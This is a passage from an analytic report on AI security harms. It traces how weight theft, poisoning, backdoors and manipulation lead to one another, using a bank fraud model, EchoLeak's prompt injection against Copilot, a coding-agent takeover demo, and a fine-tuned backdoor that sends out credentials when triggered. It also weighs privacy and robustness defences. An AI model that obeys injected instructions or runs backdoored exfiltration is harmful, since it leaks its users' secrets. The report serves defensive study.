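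This is good evidence that poisoning can make a model easier to manipulate without any trigger, but only for small images in ten categories. The method takes so much computation that Mehra and colleagues left larger collections of photographs for later work. Their results also give little support to the idea that an intruder can weaken a model in general without affecting its performance, though backdoors come much closer to that.

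### Why performance tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the marker from breach C turns up by accident in one of every 10 million ordinary payments. The bank tests its model on 100,000 payments picked at random. The chance that at least one of them has the marker is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1%.

| Random test payments | Chance that at least one has the marker |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
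| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

Even 30 million tests would probably not expose the backdoor. Only 0.2% of the bank's payments are fraudulent, and the model correctly approves any honest payment that happens to have the marker. To see a mistake, the bank needs a payment that is both marked and fraudulent. If the marker is equally rare among frauds, the chance of finding one in 100,000 random payments is about 1 in 50,000. Even if the bank did find one, it would look like any other missed fraud, and the sample would already contain about 20 of those.

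Random tests of any size would miss a marker that never occurs by accident. But if kernel programmers using AISLE's models drew tests from their own work, every test would contain the trigger. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of how often the trigger occurs in the work the model actually does.

The bank could try to guess the marker instead. If it is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take more than six years. Near misses don't help much, because the high near-trigger accuracy that Souly and colleagues measured means the model still behaves normally when a tester gets the trigger almost right.

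Other methods look inside the model for traces of a backdoor, and Microsoft (2026) has published research towards a scanner for open-weight language models. In a joint paper described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check where a model came from before they test what it does, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". They recommend a cryptographic signature, which lets a company confirm that the file it received is the one the developer published. A signature would expose a backdoor added to the file on its way to the company, but not one that the developer had unknowingly trained into the model before signing it, or a change that an intruder made in memory after the company checked the file.

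## When does one harm lead to another?

A breach that causes one harm can make another more likely. A fraud model's stolen weights can help a thief work out which payments will get past it, and an AI office assistant that follows an attacker's instructions can leak its user's files. If such links were always strong, scoring the three harms separately would add little, because each score would predict the others.

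One harm leads to another when the first harm itself makes the second easier or more likely. Harms can also occur together without being linked. For example, the clumsy intruder who planted a backdoor in the bank's model and also lowered its catch rate caused both harms with the same act.

The table below covers all six possible links. "Demonstrated" means researchers have shown the link in an experiment or a working product. "Plausible" means the reasoning is sound but the evidence covers only some of the steps. "Unsupported" means the evidence points to a shared cause or to no connection.

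| First harm | Second harm | Verdict | What the link depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed secrets | Easier manipulation | Demonstrated | How easily outsiders could already fool the model |
| Exposed secrets | Worse performance | Plausible | Whether the thief can also change the system, or the operator withdraws the model |
| Easier manipulation | Exposed secrets | Demonstrated | Whether the system can reach secrets and send them out |
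| Easier manipulation | Worse performance | Plausible | Whether the operator restricts the system in response, or other services depend on it |
| Worse performance | Exposed secrets | Plausible | Whether the model's job is to keep intruders out |
| Worse performance | Easier manipulation | Unsupported | One act of tampering can cause both |

### What a thief can calculate from the weights

Breach A leaves the bank's model unchanged, but the thief can now calculate how changing a payment would change its score.

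Suppose a fraudster can alter two features of a payment, its amount and its time, on scales where equal steps are equally easy to make. The model's loss on a fraudulent payment is high when the model scores it as honest. The gradient, *g*, lists how fast the loss rises with each feature. If *g* = (3, 4), a small step in time raises the loss faster than the same step in the amount, and a particular mixture of the two raises it fastest. For a small step *d*, the rise is approximately

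*d* · *g* = *d*₁*g*₁ + *d*₂*g*₂.

If the step's length can't exceed ε, the loss rises most when the step is in the direction of the gradient. The rise is then ε‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. With ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5.

Anyone with the weights can calculate *g* exactly without sending the bank a single payment. Real fraud models use many more features, but the calculation is the same. (Models built from decision trees have no usable gradient, so attackers need other methods for them.)

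### Inputs that fool more than one model

An outsider who doesn't have a model's weights can calculate the gradient of a different model, called a substitute, use it to craft inputs, and hope that the two models' gradients are similar. An attack transfers if inputs crafted on one model also fool another.

Nicolas Papernot and co-authors attacked commercially hosted image classifiers in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They sent inputs to each one, recorded its answers and trained a substitute to give the same answers. They then crafted inputs that fooled the substitute and sent them to the original. The classifier hosted by MetaMind got 84.24% of these inputs wrong, the one hosted by Amazon 96.19% and the one hosted by Google 88.94%.

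The same group reported in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) that 800 queries were enough for the Amazon and Google results. The substitute didn't have to be the same kind of model as the target. For example, a neural network or a logistic regression could stand in for a decision tree.

The researchers had created the target models in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in these tests was meant for customers to train on their own data, while Google Cloud Vision was a ready-made product that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The percentages also count any wrong answer as a success, but someone who wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign needs that specific wrong answer.

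Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used gradients to explain these results. An outsider steps in the direction of the substitute's gradient instead of the target's. If the angle between the two gradients is θ, the target's loss rises by

ε‖*g*‖ × cos θ.

The thief knows the target's own gradient and gains the full ε‖*g*‖. So cos θ is the share of that gain that an outsider can get without stealing anything.

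| Attacker | Gradient used | cos θ | Rise in the bank model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the weights | (3, 4) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Outsider with a good substitute | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Outsider with a poor substitute | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Outsider with a useless substitute | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

Demontis and colleagues tested this on models that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the substitutes on a different 5,900, and sent the targets no queries while preparing the attacks. The better a substitute's gradient lined up with the target's, the closer a transferred attack came to the effect of an attack computed on the target itself. Simple models made the best substitutes on average, because they learn smoother functions that change less from one training set to another. Substitutes trained on only a fifth of their 5,900 digits worked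 about as well. Tests on software that detects malicious Android apps confirmed the main findings.

The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes and smooth models. The classifiers are also small by current standards, so the success rates may not hold for the much larger models now in use. Someone with a language model's weights can still search for inputs that defeat its safeguards without the developer seeing any of the attempts.

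### How much does a leak add?

Papernot argues that keeping a model's design secret does little for its security, because an insider may leak the model, someone with a device that runs it may extract it, and an outsider can train a substitute. If he is right, leaking the weights of a model that outsiders already fool most of the time does little further harm. The experiment on Amazon's service supports him. Inputs transferred from a substitute failed less than 4% of the time, so access to the weights could have raised the attack's success rate by fewer than 4 percentage points. The largest possible increase was about 11 points for Google and about 16 for MetaMind.

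But cos θ can be well below 1, and then an attacker without the weights achieves only part of what a thief who has them can. To settle the question for a particular model, a tester has to attack it once with an outsider's access and once with the weights, using the same starting inputs and allowing the same changes to them. The difference between the two success rates is how much the leak adds to the model's susceptibility.

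Suppose the tester takes a set of fraudulent payments and lets each amount vary by up to 10%. The figures are illustrative, and the 25% for the bank's model is the worst case from the earlier example.

| Share of frauds that pass | Unchanged | Outsider's best change | Thief's best change | Added by the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 10% | 18% | 25% | 7 points |
| A model that outsiders fool more easily | 10% | 24% | 25% | 1 point |

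The thief does equally well against both models, so a test with the weights alone would make the two leaks look equally serious. With 1,000 test frauds, the 7-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to tell the two models apart.

The tester also has to use a strong attack that makes use of the weights. Some training methods leave a model with gradients that are useless to an attacker, although the model is still easy to fool in other ways. Papernot shows a case where inputs transferred from another model worked better than inputs computed directly on the target. A thief can train substitutes too, so the thief can always do at least as well as an outsider. If a test shows the outsider ahead, the tester has missed a better attack that the thief could use.

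Success rates also leave out the risk of each attempt. At the bank, 800 queries would mean 800 attempted payments, many of which might get a stolen card blocked or alert the fraud team. The thief can run those trials at home. A fair comparison therefore also counts how many payments each attacker has to send to the live system. A leak could matter a great deal even if it didn't raise the final success rate, because it would spare the attacker attempts that might give the attack away.

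The bank can get a quick estimate without simulating any attack. It has its own model's weights, so it can train a few substitutes like those an outsider might build and measure the angles between their gradients and its model's. This only shows how the substitutes compare with each other, though, because a model with a very steep gradient may be easy to fool even with a badly aligned substitute.

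### Manipulation that exposes secrets

An attacker who manipulates the bank's fraud model can get a payment approved but can't make the model send out the customer database. But manipulating an assistant that reads private files could make it disclose what they contain.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of that name, which researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. The attacker had no account and couldn't query Copilot, but could email disguised instructions to the employee. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. It then put confidential details into a link in its reply, and the employee's software opened the link automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The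 employee didn't have to click on anything and would have noticed at most a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection was "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in use. EchoLeak proves that the attack was possible against a real product, but the only known attackers were researchers.

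In this case, the attacker got in by manipulating Copilot, without an earlier break-in. The attack worked because Copilot could read an outsider's text and confidential files together, and because details from those files could reach the attacker. If they couldn't, the same instructions could have changed Copilot's answer but not revealed anything to the attacker. Copilot could read only what that employee was allowed to open, which limited the possible loss.

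Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, often have more access. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, a security research programme at Mozilla. Following a software project's ordinary-looking set-up instructions led a coding agent to open a connection that let the attacker control the computer with the developer's privileges. The project's files contained no malicious code, because the harmful part came from elsewhere while the agent was working. The attacker could then read stored passwords and access keys, and perhaps use them to get into other systems.

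A backdoor can have the same result. In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. "Abliterated" models have been edited so that they no longer refuse requests, and many people download them without checking what else has changed. For less than $50, the company fine-tuned a backdoor into the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the agent ran a program that sent the project's credentials to the researchers.

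The backdoor worked on all 50 test prompts with the trigger, and the model chose the right action on all 50 without it. With only 50 prompts of each kind, the true rates could be as low as about 94%, so the test can't rule out occasional failures that might reveal the backdoor. ProjectDiscovery also sells security products and tested its own attack. The result is still strong enough that these reservations don't change the conclusion that one harm can lead to the other. The same model couldn't have sent anything from a chat window with no access to files or commands.

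The altered weights contained only a web address, and whoever controls that address can change the program there months later. A company that inspected the model thoroughly might find the address but still couldn't know what the model would eventually steal. The trigger could also be a customer's name or a future date, in which case the attacker wouldn't need to send anything. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned training data and altered copies of models can likewise cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

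### Poisoning that helps an attacker read private records

An intruder who can add to a training database but can't read it may still learn what is in it. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that by adding a few poisoned examples, an attacker can infer much more accurately whether a record was in the training data, which is known as membership inference. The attacker adds the examples once, before training, and afterwards can only query the model.

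The attacker needs the model's answer to depend on whether the original record was in the data. Adding many copies of that record doesn't help, because the model would then memorise it either way.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier that labels a case by a majority vote among, say, the five most similar training examples. The attacker adds four copies of the target record to the training data, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, plus a slightly different record that also has the wrong label. If the original is in the data, the five closest examples are the original and its four copies, and the right label wins 3 to 2. If it isn't, the slightly different record is the fifth closest, and the wrong label wins 3 to 2. The attacker can therefore find out whether the original is in the data with one query.

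Poisoning also made the attack much more effective against neural networks, though the results were less clear-cut. With 8 poisoned examples in a collection of small photographs, the attack correctly identified a targeted training image 59% of the time, compared with 7% without poisoning. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 0.1% of images that weren't in the training data.

In the earlier hospital example, 1,000 of a town's 100,000 people were patients, so a neighbour picked at random has a 1% chance of being one. If the attack had the same error rates there, the chance that a positive result was correct would be

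(0.01 × 0.07) / (0.01 × 0.07 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 41%

without poisoning, and

(0.01 × 0.59) / (0.01 × 0.59 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 86%

with it. The attacker would also get a positive result for far more of the real patients.

Poisoning can also help an attacker extract training text. Tramèr and colleagues put a secret six-digit number into a language model's training text. An attacker typically needed 9,018 guesses to find the number, but only 230 after adding 64 poisoned sentences to that text.

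These attacks target particular records, so an attacker who wanted to check the whole town would need many poisoned examples. The researchers also did not disguise the poisoned examples, so a developer who examined the data might spot them. In a separate test of attacks on everyone's records at once, the attacker supplied up to half of the training data and cut the error rate of membership inference by a factor of eight. A hospital could realistically supply that much data if it trained a model with another hospital and neither saw the other's records, but an intruder who can slip in only a few examples could not.

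*Truth Serum* is a loose example of manipulation leading to exposed secrets. Poisoning makes the model more susceptible to queries that reveal its training data, but the secrets are exposed only when somebody sends those queries.

### Links to and from performance

A thief who knows a model's weights and training data might be able to design more damaging poison. Demontis and colleagues tested this by training several kinds of simple model on 500 clean examples and up to 125 poisoned ones. They designed some of the poison with full knowledge of the target model and some using substitute models. In a few cases, the poison designed on a substitute did more damage than the poison designed with full knowledge. This can happen because the attacker's calculation can get stuck on a mediocre solution, and a smoother substitute sometimes leads it to a better one.

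Inside knowledge therefore isn't always an advantage, and the thief also needs a way to poison the training data. Customer records alone wouldn't provide one. But someone who steals the password to the bank's training database can relabel its records, and in that case the leak does lead to worse performance.

An operator's response to manipulation can make a system perform worse. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Reddy and Gujral note that this makes Copilot less useful, because it may ignore relevant information. Crafted inputs can also disrupt other services that depend on the model. In Papernot's example, a network relies on a model to detect intrusions, and unreliable answers from the model could make the whole network unavailable.

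In the same example, worse performance could expose secrets. If the intrusion detector misses more attacks, an intruder has a better chance of getting in and copying files. Whether worse performance has this effect depends on the model's job. The bank's fraud model guards payments, so missing more fraud costs money but doesn't reveal anyone's records.

The evidence suggests that worse performance does not lead to easier manipulation. Demontis and colleagues compared simpler and more complex versions of the same kinds of model and found that the complex ones were easier to fool, even though accuracy on ordinary inputs was similar. An assessor therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy how easy it is to fool. Mehra and colleagues' poisoning lowered both a classifier's accuracy and its tolerance for crafted inputs, but the poisoning caused both effects, so they don't show that one led to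 the other. After breach B, 40% of fraudulent payments pass, but a fraudster can benefit from that without crafting an input.

### Following breach A

On the day of the theft, the bank has lost only confidentiality, and the 200 frauds that its model misses still cost it $40,000.

The thief then uses the weights to choose amounts that the model is likely to approve. Suppose the thief's gang makes 200 of the 2,000 fraudulent payments each day. If the gang didn't change the amounts, 20 of its payments would pass. With the best changes the thief can find using the weights, 50 pass, so the bank misses 230 frauds in total and loses $46,000 a day.

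How much of the extra $6,000 is due to the leak depends on what the gang would have done without it. If the gang would have built a good substitute, it could have got 36 payments through without stealing anything, and the leak accounts for the other 14, or $2,800 a day. If it wouldn't have built one, the whole $6,000 is a consequence of the theft. The bank can measure what an outsider could achieve, but it has to guess what this gang would have done.

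The bank now has to decide whether to withdraw the model. If it approves every payment in the meantime, all 2,000 frauds pass and it loses $400,000 a day, nearly nine times as much as if it had left the stolen model running. An older model that catches 85% of fraud would be a better stopgap. It would miss 300 frauds a day, costing the bank $60,000, even if the gang gained nothing by adjusting its payments. On these figures, switching to the older model would save money only if the gang made more than about 670 of the 2,000 fraudulent payments. Losing the model's service could therefore cost the bank much more than the manipulation it wanted to prevent.

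Suppose the bank keeps the stolen model running while it trains a replacement. The new weights are secret, but if the bank trains the same kind of model on similar payments, the two models' gradients will probably point in similar directions. The thief can then use the copy of the old model as a substitute for the new one, and some of the gang's adjusted payments will still pass.

The thief also has the customer records. In the experiments by Demontis and colleagues, attackers needed only data similar to the target's training data to build a useful substitute, and the bank's own records are about as similar as data can be. So even if the new model is a completely different type, the thief can train a fresh substitute for it, at least until customers' spending changes enough to make the stolen records outdated.

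## Do protections against one harm increase another?

The bank could try to train its next fraud model to reveal less about customers if somebody steals it, or to be harder to fool with adjusted payments. Researchers have methods for both, but each usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and a model that is harder to fool can also reveal more about its training data.

### Adding noise in training

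Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *T* and *T*′ be training sets that differ in a single record. By the definition that De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) use in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

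P(*M*(*T*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*T*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stricter privacy. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for rare exceptions.

Ordinary training calculates how each example in a batch would adjust the weights, then applies the average. Private training first shrinks any adjustment above a set size, which limits the influence of unusual examples. It then adds enough random noise to mask any single example's contribution. The noise has less effect in a larger batch because it is spread over more examples.

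The definition limits the success of membership inference, the attack that works out whether a record was in the training data. If *S* is the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes", the true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. This holds even if the attacker has the weights or has poisoned the other records. The poisoning attack in *Truth Serum* identified 59% of targeted images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With ε at 2, no attack could identify more than about 0.74% at the same false-positive rate.

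The table sets this ceiling beside the accuracy that De and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, pre-trained on public photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 73.5% | 96.1% |
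| 8 | Nearly 100% | 81.4% | 96.7% |

Ordinary training on the same photographs can reach about 95%. At ε = 8, private training from scratch still costs well over 10 points, yet the definition no longer rules out an almost perfect attack. (Real attacks may fall far short of the ceiling.)

Pre-training on public photographs recovers most of the lost accuracy, because the model learns general visual patterns without noise and needs the private data only for the final adjustments. But Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, question whether such results carry over to sensitive data. Public photographs often resemble those in CIFAR-10, but may have little in common with chest X-rays. The bank could have the same problem, since banks don't publish their customers' payments.

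Some researchers think this protection is stronger than most services need. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that private training defends against someone who holds the weights, while a deployed language model reveals only its outputs. This objection is fair for ordinary queries, but after breach A the thief holds the weights, and the guarantee still applies.

### What a private language model fails to learn

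Google's VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion weights, trained from the start with ε at no more than 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million passages in its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, but all the earlier Gemma models they tested had memorised some text.

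VaultGemma scored much lower than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without the privacy-protecting noise. It scored 11.24 against 39.75 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and 39.09 against 61.04 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so the noise may not explain the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier.

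A model trained with differential privacy may still make claims about things it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopaedia articles, then had another model check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of the claims made by VaultGemma, a private model, were supported, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's.

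They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 articles, including some about AI products newer than its original training data. On the AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so at the strictest setting the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. The automatic checker often disagreed with human annotators about whether the source supported a claim, but the annotators also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

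Some of this loss follows from the definition. Suppose a model trained without a customer's record would guess that customer's six-digit code one time in a million. If the record is included and ε = 2, the chance can rise only to about 7 in a million, ignoring δ. Even at ε = 8, it stays below 0.3%. The same limit applies to a useful fact that appears in only one record, such as the dose of a rare drug, so no training method can satisfy the definition and still learn that fact reliably.

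When a fact appears in *k* records, the limit loosens from a factor of e^ε to e^(*k*ε). This lets a model learn common facts, but it also means much weaker protection for a phone number that appears in 50 records. Differential privacy also offers no useful guarantee against the bank's intruder with 500 poisoned records, because at ε = 2 the factor is e^1000.

In practice, models may need to see a fact far more often than the definition requires. Ramesh and colleagues taught invented facts to GPT-2. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency. Because the definition allows a model to learn something repeated that often, better training methods might recover some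 of the lost effectiveness.

### Training on crafted inputs

Adversarial training is designed to reduce the worst-case loss. For each training example, the developer searches for the allowed change that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example.

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool but less accurate on clean images. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The ordinary one classified 95.01% of clean images correctly, but none when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The adversarially trained one classified 87.25% of clean images correctly and 46.61% under the same attack.

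*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case where some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. A classifier has to decide whether a label is +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, also +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many faint clues, for example 10,000 random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label.

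One faint clue is almost worthless, but the average of all 10,000 is typically 0.03 on the right side, with a standard deviation of 0.01. It therefore points the right way about 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will rely on it. If an attacker shifts every clue by 0.06 toward the wrong side, the average of the faint clues moves to 0.03 on the wrong side, and a classifier that uses it is right about 0.1% of the time. The shift is too small to reverse the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

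No cleverer classifier can escape this. After the attack, the strong clue usually points one way and the faint clues the other. The classifier has seen that pattern before, in the 5% of ordinary cases where the strong clue is wrong. If it trusts the strong clue, it gets those ordinary cases wrong. If it trusts the faint ones, the attacker wins. When the strong clue is right with probability *p*, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

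accuracy under attack ≤ (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × error rate on ordinary inputs.

When *p* is 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack.

More training data wouldn't help in this case, because the conflict comes from the clues themselves. The same may not be true of photographs or card payments. People recognise photographs despite faint noise, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and hard to fool. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use faint clues that people ignore.

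The paper acknowledges that a shortage of data can be part of the problem, since earlier work had shown that robust models may need more examples. Its experiments don't show, though, that more data eliminates the loss of accuracy. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered inputs when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but with more examples, normally trained models became more accurate than the robust ones.

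Better methods can narrow the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. Song and colleagues tested a method that encourages a model to treat clean and crafted inputs alike. On photographs of clothing, it raised accuracy under attack from 68.06% to 78.65% but lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 90.88% to 86.98%. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that models could avoid the conflict by relying on the causes of an outcome instead of on correlations that happen to hold in the training data. That argument concerns changes in a model's surroundings, such as a move to a different hospital, which are easier to withstand than the worst possible change chosen by an attacker.

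The bank's choice depends on how many fraudsters adjust their payments. Its present model catches 90% of ordinary frauds and 75% of those whose amounts have been changed to best evade it. Suppose adversarial training would change these rates to 88% and 84%. The new model would catch more fraud overall only if more than 18% of frauds, about 360 a day, were adjusted this way.

### Harder to fool, easier to read

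Adversarial training can also weaken privacy. Song and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to withstand image changes of different sizes and then attacked them with membership inference. Half the records used to test the attack came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Largest change in training, per pixel | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy of membership inference |
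|---|---|---|
| None | 95.01% | 57.43% |
| 2 of 255 | 93.74% | 66.54% |
| 4 of 255 | 91.19% | 72.43% |
| 8 of 255 | 87.25% | 75.67% |

Adversarial training makes the model's answers stable around each training example, but much of that stability doesn't extend to new examples. The most robust model in the table withstood the attack on 96% of its training photographs but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter a record slightly and check whether the model remains confident. If it does, the record was probably in the training data.

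All six training methods that Song and colleagues tested increased the leak on photographs of faces, and the one they tried on smartphone motion data did too. But three of the methods, which come with mathematical guarantees, didn't increase it on photographs of clothing. The clothing models trained with these three methods leaked little, partly because they had learned their training data poorly. Their accuracy on new photographs was between 74% and 86%, compared with 92% for an ordinary model.

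The method that treats clean and crafted inputs alike also reduced the leak of information about training data. On clothing images, the accuracy of membership inference fell from 64.49% to 51.49%, barely better than guessing. On face images it fell from 68.83% to 63.14%, still above the 55.85% for an ordinary model. Song and colleagues leave open whether every robust training method must leak more than ordinary training.

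Later work gives a reason to be careful with the encouraging figures. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, built stronger membership inference attacks and found that existing defences protected less than their developers had reported. They also warned that an average can hide individual records at much greater risk, so an average of 51% doesn't mean that every customer is safe.

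### Hiding part of the answer

The bank could leave the model unchanged and reveal less of its output. For example, it could divide the model's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which makes the stated probabilities less confident. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy does too. Song and colleagues found that this made membership inference less accurate.

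An attacker may be able to reverse this scaling, though. Suppose the model gives "fraud" a probability of 99.75% and "honest" 0.25%. Dividing the scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities gives about 64.6% and 35.4%. Anyone who knows the constant can raise the ratio of these probabilities to the tenth power and recover the original ones. Rounding prevents an exact recovery, and returning only "approve" or "decline" hides far more. But staff who see only the decision can't tell which payments to review first, and an outsider can still train a substitute model on the decisions.

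Protecting a chatbot can also make it less useful. A filter that blocks phone numbers will stop some leaks, but it will also stop the bank's chatbot from giving out the number for lost cards. Vassilev and colleagues note that limits on queries and on the detail of answers can interfere with legitimate uses. Some defences reword a user's input, or run several altered copies of it and combine the answers. These methods add expense and may make the answers worse.

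All of these measures control access to a weakness that remains in the model. In breach A, the thief gets the weights without the filter.

### Must something always give way?

Vassilev and colleagues write that it "may not be possible" to maximise accuracy, robustness and the other qualities of a trustworthy system at once. Vassilev (2025) called it "impossible" in a talk the same year, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, but the evidence better supports the more cautious claim.

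| Conflict | Status |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy and learning facts from a single record | Proved from the definition |
| Differential privacy and overall accuracy | Observed often; the size varies greatly with the data and pre-training |
| Robustness and accuracy | Proved for constructed cases; observed on photographs, with exceptions when data are scarce |
| Robustness and privacy of training records | Observed, with exceptions; not proved |

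Even where qualities conflict, one model may score better than another on one quality without scoring worse on the rest. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting models by their scores on each quality. If one model is at least as good as another on every score and better on at least one, the bank can discard the other. Among the remaining models, improving one score means lowering another, so the bank has to decide which matters more. This works only if testers try hard to break each new defence and measure its effect on every quality. A defence tested only against crafted inputs could look like an improvement while making the training records easier to identify.

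### Protections that leave the model alone

Access control, signed files and isolation don't change the model's weights, so they don't lower its accuracy.

Access control can reduce all three harms. The intruder in breach A needed permission to read the weights and customer records, while those in B and C needed permission to change the weights. If the bank gives each employee and program only the access it needs, one stolen password is less likely to allow any of these breaches. However, these limits slow employees' work and may prolong an outage if the only people who can repair the model are unavailable.

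Signatures protect against fewer harms. Vassilev advises organisations to record cryptographic hashes of their datasets and models, and to use certificates where possible. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking the hash and signature before loading the weights lets the bank reject a tampered file, but doesn't reveal poisoning that happened before the file was signed or stop anyone from copying it.

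Whether isolation makes an AI system less useful depends on what the bank isolates. Giving the fraud model its own graphics processor keeps out other customers' programs, including any that try to flip bits in its memory. This costs money but doesn't change the model's answers. But an office assistant becomes less useful if the bank cuts it off from outside email to block an attack like EchoLeak.

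The three protections can stop an intruder from planting a backdoor or stealing the weights, but they don't make an intact model harder to fool. A fraudster who has never broken in can still get more payments through by adjusting the amounts. To prevent that, the bank has to change the model or add another check on payments.

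## Should an assessment score the three harms separately?

Before the bank pays for any of these protections, it has to decide how much harm each kind of breach would do. Security assessors usually rate this harm as low, moderate or high. Some give the whole system one rating, while others rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. One rating can't distinguish stolen customer records from a corrupted model. Separate ratings do better, but they can still be the same for a model that has come to perform poorly and a model with a backdoor.

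### Impact levels and the high-water mark

Under FIPS 199, a US agency assigns an impact level to each of the three security objectives, based on an estimate of the harm that the agency or individuals could suffer if that objective failed. NIST lists effects for each level, and any one of them can justify assigning that level.

| Level | Main functions | Financial loss | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
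| Low | Continue, but noticeably less effective | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | Continue, but significantly less effective | Significant | Significant, but not life-threatening |
| High | One or more stop | Major | Severe, including deaths or life-threatening injuries |

NIST does not attach sums of money to these words, so each organisation has to decide what counts as a major loss. The same theft could be "major" for a small bank and only "significant" for a large one.

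An agency rates every type of information in a system, then takes the highest rating for each objective. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds live sensor readings and routine office records. Disclosing the readings would do no harm, but wrong or missing readings could be disastrous. The office records rate low on all three objectives. The system therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability.

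The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an outsider who learned how the system works could do damage. They may raise a rating in this way, but no system can be rated below low, because even a system full of public data has passwords and other internal information to protect. A rating of low can therefore mean a small loss or no loss at all.

FIPS 199 rates information, not programs. NIST recognised that running programs also need protection, but assumed for simplicity that the ratings for information would capture the worst case. This assumption fits a model badly, because its weights are information but function as a program. An assessor who rates the customer records but thinks of the model as a program could leave it unrated, so the bank should list the weights as a separate type of information.

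The weights may also need a higher confidentiality rating than their owner expects. In *SAFE-AI*, a security guide from the US non-profit MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that changes after exposure to sensitive data must be treated as sensitive too, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. By that rule, the bank's fraud model needs at least the same confidentiality rating as the payment records it was trained on.

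A companion standard, FIPS 200, then reduces the three ratings to one by taking the highest:

overall level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability).

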